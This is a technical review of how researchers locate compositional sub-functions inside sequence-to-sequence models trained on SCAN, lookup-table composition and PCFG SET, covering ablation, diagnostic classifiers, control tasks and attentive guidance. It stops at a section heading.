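# Locating compositional sub-functions in sequence-to-sequence models trained on SCAN, lookup tables and PCFG SET

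## The tasks, the models and what a separable sub-function would be

Compositional generalisation is the ability to interpret a new combination of familiar parts. Someone who knows the verb "jump" and the adverb "twice" can follow the instruction "jump twice" on first hearing it. Researchers have studied this ability in neural networks using small artificial languages whose words and rules they wrote themselves. The networks are mostly sequence-to-sequence models, in which an encoder reads an input sequence, such as a command, and a decoder writes an output sequence, such as a list of actions.

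When a trained model of this kind receives "jump twice" and correctly writes JUMP JUMP, the output doesn't show whether one part of the network represents "jump" and another represents "twice". The network may instead have stored an answer for the whole phrase, or learned a pattern that happens to cover it, in which case nothing inside it corresponds to either word.

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic representations and criticise benchmarks for mostly testing behaviour. The older debate was about representations. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and that only a mind whose representations have reusable parts would show this regularity. A model's behaviour doesn't reliably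 show whether it has such parts, so one has to examine its internals. A model can reach correct answers by a shortcut, and one that has such parts can still answer wrongly if a later component corrupts their output.

A sub-function is a part of the task's computation that could be located in its own part of the network. In an artificial language, researchers know which sub-functions to look for. There are three kinds: primitives, which are basic words with their own meaning, such as "jump"; modifiers, which change the meaning of what they apply to, such as "twice"; and function applications, which are the steps that compute a function's output from its argument, such as reversing a string.

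### Three languages with known parts

SCAN is the best-known of the languages. Lake and Baroni (2018) built it from 13 input words and 6 output actions in *Generalization without Systematicity*. The verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" each name one action. "Left" puts a left turn before the action, "opposite left" puts two left turns before it, and "around left" alternates a left turn with the action four times. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat whatever they apply to. "And" joins two commands in order, while "after" reverses the order. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The grammar has no recursion, so the language is finite, with exactly 20,910 commands.

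Even SCAN commands can be divided into parts in more than one way. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) describe "around" and "opposite" as second-order modifiers, because they act on "left" or "right" as well as on the verb. A network could process "around right" as two parts or as a single unit and produce the correct actions either way.

Researchers split the 20,910 commands into training and test sets in several ways, each of which tests something different. The random split puts 80% of the commands in the training set and the rest in the test set. This is an easy test, since Lake and Baroni found that even with only 2% of the commands in training, every test command without a conjunction also occurred in the training set, eight times on average. Vegner and colleagues suspect that the random split requires only the weakest grade of systematicity, in which familiar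 words appear in positions they have already occupied.

The length split trains on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tests on the 3,920 that need 24 to 48. The add-jump split is closest to the opening question. The model is trained on the bare command "jump" and on the other verbs in every combination, then tested on every longer command containing "jump", such as "jump twice" and "jump around left". This split has 14,670 training items and 7,706 test items. These add up to more than SCAN's 20,910 commands because Lake and Baroni repeated "jump" in the training file until it made up about a tenth of the items. Without the repeats, the training set has 13,204 different commands.

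The primitives in the lookup-table task have no regularity for a learner to work out, unlike the meanings of SCAN's words. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, wanted primitives that require only rote learning, so that any remaining difficulty lies in combining them. A table maps each of the eight 3-bit strings to a 3-bit string, with no two inputs sharing an output, so there are 8! = 40,320 possible tables. The experimenters draw eight at random. Every output is a legal input, so any table can follow any other or itself, and the eight tables yield 64 ordered pairs. If table *g* turns 000 into 010, and table *c* turns 010 into 101, then a model that receives 000 with the instruction "first *g*, then *c*" must write 010101, the intermediate result followed by the final one.

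Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019), in *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, used the same eight-table design with four test sets of rising difficulty:

- held-out inputs: two of the eight input strings for each pair of tables;
- held-out compositions: eight pairs that never occur in training;
- held-out tables: pairs that contain table 7 or table 8, which the model otherwise meets only alone;
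- new compositions: pairs made from tables 7 and 8 together.

PCFG SET is larger and allows nesting. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (*Compositionality decomposed*, 2019) generate its inputs with a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules that each have a probability. An input names one or more string-edit functions and the strings they apply to. Six functions take one string, and four take two strings separated by a comma.

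| Function | Example input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| copy | A B C D | A B C D |
| reverse | A B C D | D C B A |
| shift | A B C D | B C D A |
| swap | A B C D | D B C A |
| repeat | A B C D | A B C D A B C D |
| echo | A B C D | A B C D D |
| append | A B , C D | A B C D |
| prepend | A B , C D | C D A B |
| remove_first | A B , C D | C D |
| remove_second | A B , C D | A B |

The functions apply recursively, so the output of one can be the argument of another. In "append swap F G H , repeat I J", "swap" gives H G F, "repeat" gives I J I J, and "append" joins them into H G F I J I J. Hupkes and colleagues tuned the grammar so that the lengths and nesting depths of the inputs match those of English sentences in a translation corpus. To discourage memorisation, they drew the strings from an alphabet of 520 symbols and never used the same string argument twice. The data set has about 100,000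 input-output pairs, 85% of which are for training.

For locating sub-functions, the kind of function a task uses matters more than the task's size. A lookup table follows no rule, so a network must store its eight entries, and only the chaining of tables can be general. A string-edit function in PCFG SET is a procedure that works on strings the network has never seen. It can also be the only function in an input, as in "reverse A B C", whereas "twice" in SCAN always needs something to repeat, so "reverse" is easier to isolate in an experiment.

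### Where a sub-function could sit

In the simplest recurrent model, the encoder takes in the command one word at a time. At step $t$ it combines the vector for the current word, $w_t$, with its own previous hidden state:

$$h_t = f_E(h_{t-1}, w_t).$$

The last hidden state, $h_T$, becomes the decoder's starting state. The decoder produces one action per step, using its own previous state and the previous action. All its information about the command comes through $h_T$, a single vector of a few hundred numbers. Even if the model has separate places for "jump" and "twice", both must be encoded in that vector.

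Attention loosens this bottleneck. The decoder keeps access to all the encoder's hidden states and at step $i$ receives a weighted average of them,

$$c_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_{it} h_t,$$

where the weights $\alpha_{it}$ are positive, sum to one and depend on how well each encoder state matches the decoder's current state. A large weight on the position of "twice" means that the decoder draws mostly on that position at that step. This does not make the position a clean record of one word, though, because each $h_t$ also carries traces of the words before it.

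Most of the recurrent models have gates, which control how much of the old state survives each step. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has two kinds. Baan and colleagues give its equations, leaving out the constant terms:

$$z_t = \sigma(U_z h_{t-1} + W_z x_t), \qquad r_t = \sigma(U_r h_{t-1} + W_r x_t),$$

$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh\big(U(r_t \circ h_{t-1}) + W x_t\big), \qquad h_t = z_t \circ \tilde{h}_t + (1-z_t)\circ h_{t-1}.$$

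Here $x_t$ is the current input, the $W$ and $U$ matrices hold the learned weights, $\circ$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters the proposed new state $\tilde{h}_t$. The update gate $z_t$ sets how much of that proposal replaces the old state in each coordinate, from almost none near 0 to almost all near 1. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) works similarly but has a separate memory cell and more gates. A unit, also called a neuron, is one coordinate of a hidden state or of a gate. A hidden unit can hold information such as which table comes next, while a gate unit acts on information the network already holds, so there is reason to examine both when searching for sub-functions.

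The transformer has no recurrence. As Ruiz, Ainslie and Ontañón (2021) summarise in *Iterative Decoding for Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, each encoder layer has a self-attention module and a feed-forward module, and each decoder layer has a further attention module over the encoder's output. Self-attention lets each position in a sequence collect information from other positions, using several parallel heads with their own weights. The PCFG SET transformer of Hupkes and colleagues has eight heads per layer and six layers on each side. The feed-forward module then transforms each position separately. Both modules add their output to a running vector for that position. Since only attention moves information between positions, the effect of "twice" on a verb elsewhere in the command has to travel through some attention head. The natural components to search are therefore heads,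 feed-forward neurons and the individual weights behind them.

### What the scores show about the first models

The early behavioural results explain why researchers began looking inside these networks. Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of recurrent models on SCAN. The best reached 99.8% on the random split, 20.8% on the length split and 1.2% on the add-jump split. A parallel test with "turn left" in place of "jump" reached 90.3%, apparently because the action LTURN occurs in the outputs of many other training commands, whereas JUMP occurs in none.

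The model could be highly accurate without having learned the rule. In a typical run of the "turn left" test, all 45 errors were on conjunctions in which one half was plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice". For example, the model failed on "jump right and turn left" but handled "jump right and turn left twice". Its ability to combine "jump" with other words also improved gradually. With eight training commands that combined "jump" with other words, the model got 38.3% of the new ones right; with 32, it got 88.4%. A model with a single reusable rule for "twice" should not need so many examples to apply it to "jump".

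Lake and Baroni also measured the cosine similarity between the encoder's final hidden states for different commands, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The nearest neighbour of "run" was "look", with a cosine of 0.73. The nearest neighbour of "jump", which the model had seen only in isolation, was "run", at 0.15. The failure on "jump twice" could therefore come from how the model represents "jump" as much as from how it handles "twice". Even a working mechanism for "twice" would not help if the encoder represented "jump" in a form that the mechanism could not process as a verb.

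Loula and colleagues used only familiar words, so unfamiliarity with a word could not explain a failure. The model scored 98.43% when the training data left out "jump around right" but kept "around right" with the other verbs. It scored 2.46% when the training data left out "around right" with every verb, although "around left" and "right" were both common in the data. The network seems to treat "around right" as one part and fill in the verb, though accuracy alone cannot confirm this.

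Liška and colleagues trained 50,000 networks on the lookup tables and tested them on held-out inputs to the 64 pairs of tables. Most did better than chance but far worse than a network that composed the tables would. About 2% of the networks exceeded 80% accuracy, and 0.75% exceeded 90%. Success depended less on a network's starting weights than on seemingly minor factors such as the order of the training tasks. The same architecture can therefore reach different solutions to the same task, so a finding about the internals of one trained network may not hold for another.

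Models failed less severely on PCFG SET. Hupkes and colleagues' transformer got 92% of ordinary test items right, 72% when the test contained pairs of functions that were never adjacent in training, and 50% when the inputs were longer than any in training. Their LSTM model scored 79%, 53% and 30% on the same three tests. On inputs with a single function, however, all their models were at ceiling. Researchers who study one function at a time therefore have a successful behaviour to explain, which the add-jump split does not offer.

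Transformers with ordinary training still do poorly on SCAN's length and add-jump splits. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025) report that an ordinary transformer reaches 99.85% accuracy on the random split, but only 13.58% on length and 0.40% on add-jump. Their own system exceeds 99% on every split because it works from an explicit set of the language's rules. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two open language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and got 11.9% and 18.4% on the length split. Their best result after reinforcement learning was 23.4%. On PCFG SET, Ruiz and colleagues (2021) raised a transformer's accuracy from 34.2% to 93.3% on longer inputs, and from 64.8% to 97.8% on new function pairs, by training it to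 carry out one function at a time and by changing how it encodes positions and copies symbols.

### What a separable part has to do

To claim that a group of units implements "twice" in the network, a researcher has to intervene on those units. The basic intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution and leaves the rest of the network running. Zero ablation sets the component's output to 0. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (Baroni, 2019) reports that when Lakretz and colleagues fixed a very small number of units in a language model at 0, the model's performance on long-distance subject-verb agreement fell towards chance.

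Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs $D$:

$$\text{zero: } a \leftarrow 0, \qquad \text{mean: } a \leftarrow \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} a(x).$$

Whether a unit is set to 0 or to its average affects the result. If a unit's value stays near 0.8 on every command, it carries no information about the input, but later layers may have come to rely on that constant. Setting the unit to 0 can then do damage that looks like the loss of a function. Setting it to its average over a set of reference inputs keeps the constant and removes only the variation from one input to another. However, this also preserves whatever the reference inputs have in common, so averaging over commands that all contain "twice" would leave the information about "twice" in place.

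Ablation allows three separate tests of the claim that a group of components $G$ carries out a sub-function $f$. $G$ is necessary if removing it breaks $f$, so that a model without its "twice" group can no longer carry out "jump twice" or "walk twice". $G$ is sufficient if $f$ still works when everything except $G$ is ablated. $G$ is selective if removing it leaves the other functions intact, so that the model without its "twice" group still handles "jump thrice", "jump left" and plain "jump".

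Necessity, sufficiency and selectivity can each hold without the others. The layer that turns the decoder's state into actions is necessary for "twice" but not selective, because it is necessary for everything else too. The whole network is sufficient for "twice", so sufficiency is only informative about a small group of components. If a network has two copies of the same mechanism, either copy may be sufficient while neither is necessary, because the other still works when one is removed. An experiment that only removes components would therefore miss both copies.

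Sufficiency is also hard to apply literally to a modifier. Every SCAN command with "twice" also contains a verb or a turn, so a network reduced to its "twice" group would have nothing to repeat. The experimenter must either keep the parts of the network that handle primitives and output or study functions that can stand alone, as those of PCFG SET can. The kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. If a group implements "twice" and nothing else, a model without it should respond to "jump twice" with something like a single JUMP, or with the wrong number of JUMPs. If the model outputs WALK LTURN instead, the ablation has damaged more than the modifier.

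In one network, the role of each unit is known in advance. Before their large search, Liška and colleagues designed a recurrent layer of 29 units for the lookup-table task and trained the network directly to use each unit as they intended. Eight units mark the current table, eight mark the next table, six hold the input bits, three track which output bit is due, and four store the bits already written. When the first table is done, the contents of the "next table" units move to the "current table" units, and the bits just written become the new input. The researchers then trained the connections from this layer to the output on single tables only. The network answered 96% of all single and paired tasks correctly.

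In a network with this layout, setting the eight "next table" units to zero should make the network fail on pairs of tables but not on single tables, and silencing one "current table" unit should make it fail on one table. Separable sub-functions would show this pattern under ablation. The design proves that an ordinary recurrent network can implement such a solution, but Liška and colleagues do not claim that the solution is natural or that training on examples alone would find it. In a network trained in the usual way, nobody knows in advance what each unit does. Before ablating any "next table" units, researchers must first guess which ones they are, for instance by training a simple classifier to predict the table from the hidden state.

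## Reading a sub-function from hidden units with diagnostic classifiers

A diagnostic classifier, often called a probe, is a simple model that predicts a variable from the activations of a trained network. The researcher chooses a variable that they think the network tracks. If the classifier predicts it correctly on new sequences, the activations contain information about the variable. The classifier's weights then indicate which units carry that information, and those units are candidates for ablation.

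The procedure has four steps:

1. State the hypothesis as a variable with a value at every time step, such as the lookup table that the network is applying.
2. Freeze the network, run it on many sequences, and store the hidden state $h_t$ at each step together with the variable's value $v_t$.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict $v_t$ from $h_t$, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
4. Test the classifier on sequences that it did not see during its own training.

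For a variable with $K$ possible values, the classifier computes the probability of each value $k$ as

$$P(v_t = k \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(a_k \cdot h_t + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(a_j \cdot h_t + b_j)}.$$

Here $a_k$ contains one weight per hidden unit, and $b_k$ is a constant. Each unit's activation, multiplied by its weight, counts for or against the value $k$. If the variable is a number, the classifier becomes a linear regression, $\hat{v}_t = a \cdot h_t + b$. The sum can combine weak signals from many units, so no single unit has to track the variable.

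### Two ways to work out a sum

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) named the method in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. Their artificial language consists of fully bracketed sums of whole numbers from −10 to 10, and the network has to produce the answer. They trained 20 GRUs, each with 15 hidden units, on sums with 1, 2, 4, 5 or 7 numbers, and tested them on sums with up to 9. These networks are simpler than sequence-to-sequence models, since they read the sum one symbol at a time and a linear layer turns the last hidden state into a single number. Most of the GRUs generalised well to new lengths, so they had a successful procedure to explain.

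The researchers considered two procedures that would give correct answers. The recursive strategy works out each inner bracket separately and stores the unfinished result of the outer bracket until it is needed. The cumulative strategy keeps one running total for the whole sum and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It has to remember whether it is currently adding or subtracting, which the researchers call the mode, but it stores no earlier results. The two strategies require different values in memory while the network reads ( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) ):

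| After reading | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | the last bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative strategy | 5 | 3 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Recursive strategy | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 | −1 |

After the 3, for example, the running total is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, while the value of the current bracket is 2 − 3 = −1. Hupkes and colleagues trained one classifier to predict each sequence of values from the states of their best GRU. On 5,000 sums with nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and correct values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. A third classifier predicted the mode with 98% to 100% accuracy on sums with up to five numbers and 93% on sums with nine.

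The evidence for the cumulative strategy is weaker than it appears from these figures. In a sum whose brackets all open at the start, such as ( ( 5 − 2 ) + 3 ), both strategies produce the same values at every step. They differ only when a bracket opens later, and the cumulative classifier did badly on sums where every inner bracket is on the right. This may be partly because the GRU also made larger errors on those sums, and a network that gets the final answer wrong is unlikely to have had the right total at earlier steps. The predicted values also drifted at every symbol, whereas the true total changes only when a number arrives. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the network roughly approximates the cumulative strategy and probably integrates each number more gradually.

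They used linear classifiers because these can read out information already present but have little capacity to compute it. This suits hidden units, which feed straight into a linear output layer. Gates are harder to interpret, because a gate's value affects the network only after a multiplication and a nonlinear function. A more complex classifier could allow for that, but Hupkes and colleagues warn that it might also find features that the network never uses. Classifiers can still extract some information from gates. *Under the Hood* (2018) describes classifiers that predict grammatical number, singular or plural, from the hidden state, the memory cell and the three gates of an LSTM language model. All of them beat chance (50%), and those on the hidden state and the memory cell did best.

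### From a classifier to a group of units

Baan and colleagues used the classifier's weights to find a small set of units, which they call a functional group. They ranked the units by the absolute value of their weights, since a large negative weight affects the prediction as much as a large positive one. Starting from the top, they added units one at a time until the classifier, using only those units, reached 95% of its accuracy with all units. If the full classifier is 98% accurate, for example, the group must reach 93.1%.

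The ranking follows *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, in which Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) predicted parts of speech and other properties of words from the hidden units of translation and language models. A classifier with several labels gives each unit a separate weight for each label, so they had to merge the labels' rankings into one. For each label, they took the top units that together held a small percentage of the total absolute weight, and pooled these units across labels. They then raised the percentage step by step and added each newly selected unit to the end of the ranking.

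Absolute weight is an imperfect measure of importance. A unit whose activation barely varies needs a larger weight to have the same effect as one that varies widely. The weights also depend on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that researchers often add to the classifier's training loss. Dalvi and colleagues minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2,$$

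where $x_i$ is a word, $l_i$ is its correct label, $\theta$ contains all the weights, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of two penalties. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, and it pushes many of them to zero. If ten units carry nearly the same signal, L1 tends to keep one and discard the other nine. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and it favours sharing: a single weight of 1 costs 1, while ten weights of 0.1 cost only 0.1 in total. The same network can therefore appear to store a variable in one unit or in ten, depending on the penalty.

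Dalvi and colleagues combined the two penalties, each at a strength of 0.00001, which reduced accuracy on English parts of speech only from 94.01% to 93.40%. A later paper, *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), chooses the strengths with a formula that favours settings where the top-ranked units predict much better than the bottom-ranked ones and overall accuracy falls little. Baan and colleagues used no regularisation because they wanted to compare how widely models trained in different ways spread the same information, and a penalty would have influenced the result. Without a penalty, however, the loss doesn't determine how the classifier divides weight among interchangeable units.

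Dalvi and colleagues tested their ranking of units by setting all but the selected units to zero. On English parts of speech in the translation model, the classifier was 93.5% accurate with all units, 69.8% with the top tenth and 15.8% with the bottom tenth, so the ranking reflects which units the classifier relies on. But when they retrained the classifier on the selected units alone, accuracy was 89.1% with the top tenth and 80.6% with the bottom tenth. The units with the smallest weights still contained much of the information, so a highly ranked group need not be the only one that encodes the variable.

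Retraining also changes how large a functional group appears to be. With retraining, the top tenth of the units is enough to reach the threshold of 88.8%, which is 95% of this classifier's full accuracy. Without retraining, even the top fifth reaches only 84.1%. Group sizes are therefore comparable only between studies that build the groups in the same way. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) also point out in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that researchers commonly use the same classifier to rank the units and to evaluate the ranking, so a poor score may mean either a bad ranking or a bad classifier.

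### Input labels and computed labels

The significance of high accuracy depends on the variable being predicted. Suppose a SCAN encoder reads "jump around left twice" and a classifier predicts the current word from the hidden state. At the fourth step the correct label is "twice", which the encoder has just received as input. Success shows only that the hidden state still encodes the word, not that the network has a mechanism for repeating actions.

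A classifier can predict labels of this kind nearly as well from an untrained network as from a trained one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) predicted parts of speech, which depend largely on the word itself. A linear classifier was 97.2% accurate on the first layer of ELMo, a pretrained language model, and 96.3% accurate on a recurrent network with random weights that received ELMo's basic word vectors. The accuracy on an untrained network is therefore the baseline for an input label.

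The table label that Baan and colleagues used in the encoder is also an input label, since it names the table in the word just read, so it is more useful for comparing how many units different models need than for showing that any of them composes tables. They also predicted the current time step. This requires a little more of the network, because the same table name can come second or third in the input, and the network needs a memory of earlier words to distinguish the two cases.

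A computed label is one that the network cannot copy from its current input. For example, the correct output for "jump around left twice" is LTURN JUMP repeated eight times, or 16 actions, because "around left" produces four repetitions and "twice" doubles them. In the simplest recurrent model, the decoder's only new input at each step is the previous action.

| Decoder step | Previous action | Correct output | Turn within "around" | Repetition |
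|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | LTURN | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | LTURN | JUMP | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | JUMP | LTURN | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | LTURN | JUMP | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | JUMP | LTURN | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | LTURN | JUMP | 4 | 2 |
| 17 | JUMP | end of sequence | none | none |

In a command such as "jump around left twice", the previous action is JUMP at steps 3, 9 and 17, but the decoder has to stop at step 17, so its hidden state must distinguish these steps. One hypothesis is that the hidden state tracks the current repetition, which is the first for steps 1 to 8 and the second for steps 9 to 16. To test this, a researcher would record the decoder's hidden states on many commands with "twice", train a classifier to predict the repetition from them, and test it on commands with a verb absent from its training data. The 95% procedure would then select a group of units.

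If the decoder uses that group only to count repetitions, ablating it should make the decoder stop after 8 actions or continue past 16, while still outputting a jump after each turn.

The repetition is easy to confuse with the step number. A classifier that could read only the step number would get every repetition in this command right by answering 2 from step 9 onwards. SCAN decoders probably do encode the step number. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, reduced the hidden states of SCAN decoders to the two dimensions along which they vary most and found signs that the states track position in the output. They note that the task requires some record of progress, since a model carrying out "turn left twice and walk around right thrice" must keep track of how many left turns it has made.

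Mixing commands whose repeated part differs in length solves this problem. The second repetition begins at step 2 in "jump twice", step 3 in "jump left twice", step 4 in "jump opposite left twice" and step 9 in "jump around left twice". Step 4 therefore belongs to the second repetition in "jump left twice" and "jump opposite left twice" but to the first in "jump around left twice", so a classifier can no longer predict the repetition from the step number alone.

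Newman and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a computed label, though for a language of nested brackets rather than SCAN. The classifier used the hidden states of small LSTMs to predict whether the sequence could end at a given point, which is possible only when no bracket is open. A closing bracket looks the same whether or not other brackets remain open, so the network has to compute this from the earlier brackets. The classifier was 100% accurate on sequences of familiar length and between 90% and 100% accurate on sequences about ten times longer.

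### Classifiers on SCAN models

Literature searches found only one study that trains diagnostic classifiers on SCAN models, and none on PCFG SET models. *Assessing incrementality in sequence-to-sequence models* (2019) measures how much an encoder remembers of the words it has already read. Ulmer, Hupkes and Bruni trained 15 LSTM models with attention and 15 without, each with 128 hidden units. For every encoder step after the first, they trained classifiers to predict whether each of the five most frequent words had occurred at each earlier step. They then averaged the accuracies, giving different weight to words at different distances.

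Ulmer and colleagues expected the models without attention to retain more information, because their decoder depends entirely on the encoder's last state. Models with and without attention scored almost the same. They suggest that the test commands, which averaged 6.8 words, were too short to challenge either kind.

Across the 30 networks, higher classifier accuracy went with lower accuracy on SCAN. This correlation could reflect the difference between the two architectures rather than any harm from retaining earlier words. The models with attention did better on SCAN, and their decoders can return to any earlier encoder state, so their later states have less need to retain those words.

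These results give little evidence of where "twice" or "around" might be in the network. The labels concern words that the encoder received earlier, so the classifiers test memory rather than the application of a modifier. Ulmer and colleagues also averaged over all their classifiers and did not rank units. The repetition experiment on "jump around left twice" therefore remains a proposal. Researchers have studied SCAN's parts in other ways, such as editing the encodings of individual words.

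### A readable variable may be unused

A network can contain information that has no effect on its output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties that the training task does not require. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a language model chose the wrong candidate, a linear classifier on its final layer still identified the right one with 73.9% accuracy, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

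One unit in the arithmetic GRU may be an example. Hupkes and colleagues saw that two of the model's 15 units changed sharply whenever the mode switched from adding to subtracting. One had a clear negative weight in the output layer, while the other had almost no direct influence on the output, though it might have acted through other units. A classifier for the mode could give both units large weights, so its weights would not show which unit had the larger direct effect on the output.

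The best reply is to intervene on the units that the classifier selects. Dalvi and colleagues removed units from their translation model in the order ranked by their part-of-speech and semantic classifiers. Translation suffered more than when they started with the units they had independent reason to think least important, but less than when they started with units whose behaviour recurred across separately trained models. The classifiers had therefore found units that mattered for translation, though not the ones that mattered most. A more specific intervention provides stronger evidence. In preliminary experiments, the same group changed the values of units associated with verb tense and could control whether the translation was in the present or past tense.

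For SCAN, the units in a functional group for "twice" should be treated as candidates until ablating them causes the errors expected from losing that sub-function. Failure to find a group is also inconclusive, because the network may represent the variable in a form that a linear classifier cannot decode.

### The classifier may do the work itself

Hewitt and Liang also object that if the hidden states preserve the whole input, a powerful enough classifier with enough training data can learn any function of that input. Its accuracy then reflects what the classifier has learned and may be weak evidence about the network.

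They proposed control tasks to measure this. A control task uses the same words and the same set of labels as the real task, but it assigns each word a label at random. In their part-of-speech experiment, a word might receive the label for a plural noun and keep it wherever it appears. There is no pattern for the network to have learned, so the classifier has to memorise the labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the classifier's selectivity:

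$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Classifier | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger classifier scored a tenth of a point higher on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random one. Its high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about the language model. Reducing it to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task but made it much worse at memorising. These results support using linear classifiers, although even the linear one memorised a good deal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still presents selectivity as the way to separate what a classifier can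 fit from what the activations encode.

Control tasks have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a classifier can solve the control task optimally by looking up the labels in the training data, without learning anything. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced a trained language model with a random one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network's representations as well as on the classifier, so the classifier may not be the cause of low selectivity.

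The standard control task is nearly useless for SCAN because the language has only 13 words. If a hidden state clearly distinguishes all 13, a linear classifier can usually learn any assignment of labels to them, even a random one. Selectivity for the current word would then be close to zero even in a network that represents words well. A better safeguard is to test the classifier on material it could not have memorised. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) defends this approach in a study of letter counting, where no word used to train a classifier appeared in its test set. The equivalent for SCAN is to hold out whole commands.

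Held-out commands prevent memorisation, but the classifier can still compute a label, such as the repetition label, from other information in the hidden state. Suppose the decoder's state contains the step number and, separately, the word "around", "opposite" or "left". Those words determine the length of the part to be repeated, which is 8 actions for "jump around left". A linear classifier can subtract that length from the step number and predict "second repetition" whenever the result is above zero. It would be accurate on new commands even if the network never represented repetitions.

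The total number of actions is a safer label, because a linear classifier cannot compute it from the separate words. "Jump" requires 1 action and "jump twice" 2, so adding "twice" adds 1. "Jump around left" requires 8 and "jump around left twice" 16, so here "twice" adds 8. No fixed weight for "twice" can produce both increases. If a linear regression on the encoder's last state predicts the number of actions correctly for all these commands, the network must already have combined the modifiers. It may have multiplied, or it may have stored a separate code for each of the 21 phrases that SCAN can build from "jump" without a conjunction. The regression would fit either network equally well.

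## Functional groups in recurrent models with and without attention supervision

Baan and colleagues looked for sub-functions by comparing models that compose lookup tables with models of the same architecture that fail to. Ordinary training almost never produces a network that composes tables, so they obtained the successful models through attentive guidance, an extra loss that trains the decoder to attend to a specified input word at each step.

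### How attentive guidance works

Hupkes, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance* because they suspected that recurrent models can't distinguish meaningful parts of an input from accidental ones. For example, in "the man with the hat walks in the park", "walks in the park" is a reusable part, while "hat walks in" is not, however often it occurs. An attention target marks the meaningful parts directly.

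Their version of the lookup-table task treats each 3-bit string as a single symbol and requires the model to copy the input string before it applies the first table. The input "001 t2 t1" means "apply table 2 to 001, then apply table 1 to the result". Its targets are:

| Decoder step | Correct output | Word to attend to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | 001 |
| 2 | 000 | t2 |
| 3 | 011 | t1 |

As *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) points out, each lookup depends only on the previous output and the current table. The target pattern therefore directs the decoder to the one input word it needs. The extra loss compares this pattern with the attention weights that the decoder computes:

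$$\mathcal{L}_{AG} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{it}\log \alpha_{it}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of output symbols, $T$ is the number of input words, and $\alpha_{it}$ is the decoder's attention weight on word $t$ at step $i$. The target $a_{it}$ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others, so only the weight on the correct word affects the loss. The loss at a step is 1.10 if the decoder spreads its attention evenly over three words, and 0.11 if it puts a weight of 0.9 on the correct word.

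Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss and the usual loss on the output symbols. At test time the model receives no target pattern and computes its own attention, so guided and unguided models differ only in their learned weights.

Hupkes and colleagues tried hidden layers of 32 to 512 units and several forms of attention. No unguided configuration averaged more than 30% on held-out data, although all fitted the training data almost perfectly. Even the smallest guided models did better. To test whether concentrated attention was enough, the researchers forced unguided models to concentrate their attention without specifying where, and found no similar improvement.

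Baan and colleagues trained five guided and five unguided GRU models with 512 hidden units each. The training set is tiny for networks of this size. By the breakdown of the task in Korrel (2018), in *From Sequence to Attention*, a master's thesis on attentive guidance and its successor, only 232 of the 576 possible items remain for training. Averaged over all five models of each kind, the test scores were:

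| Test set | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | 21% | 100% |
| Held-out compositions | 22% | 100% |
| Held-out tables | 5% | 93% |
| New compositions | 2% | 87% |

The main comparison averages three models of each kind. Guided models score 82% on new compositions, and unguided models score 1%. The test set has only 32 items, because lookup tables 7 and 8 form four ordered pairs with eight inputs each. The best guided models made one mistake and the worst made ten.

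### Where the models encode the current table

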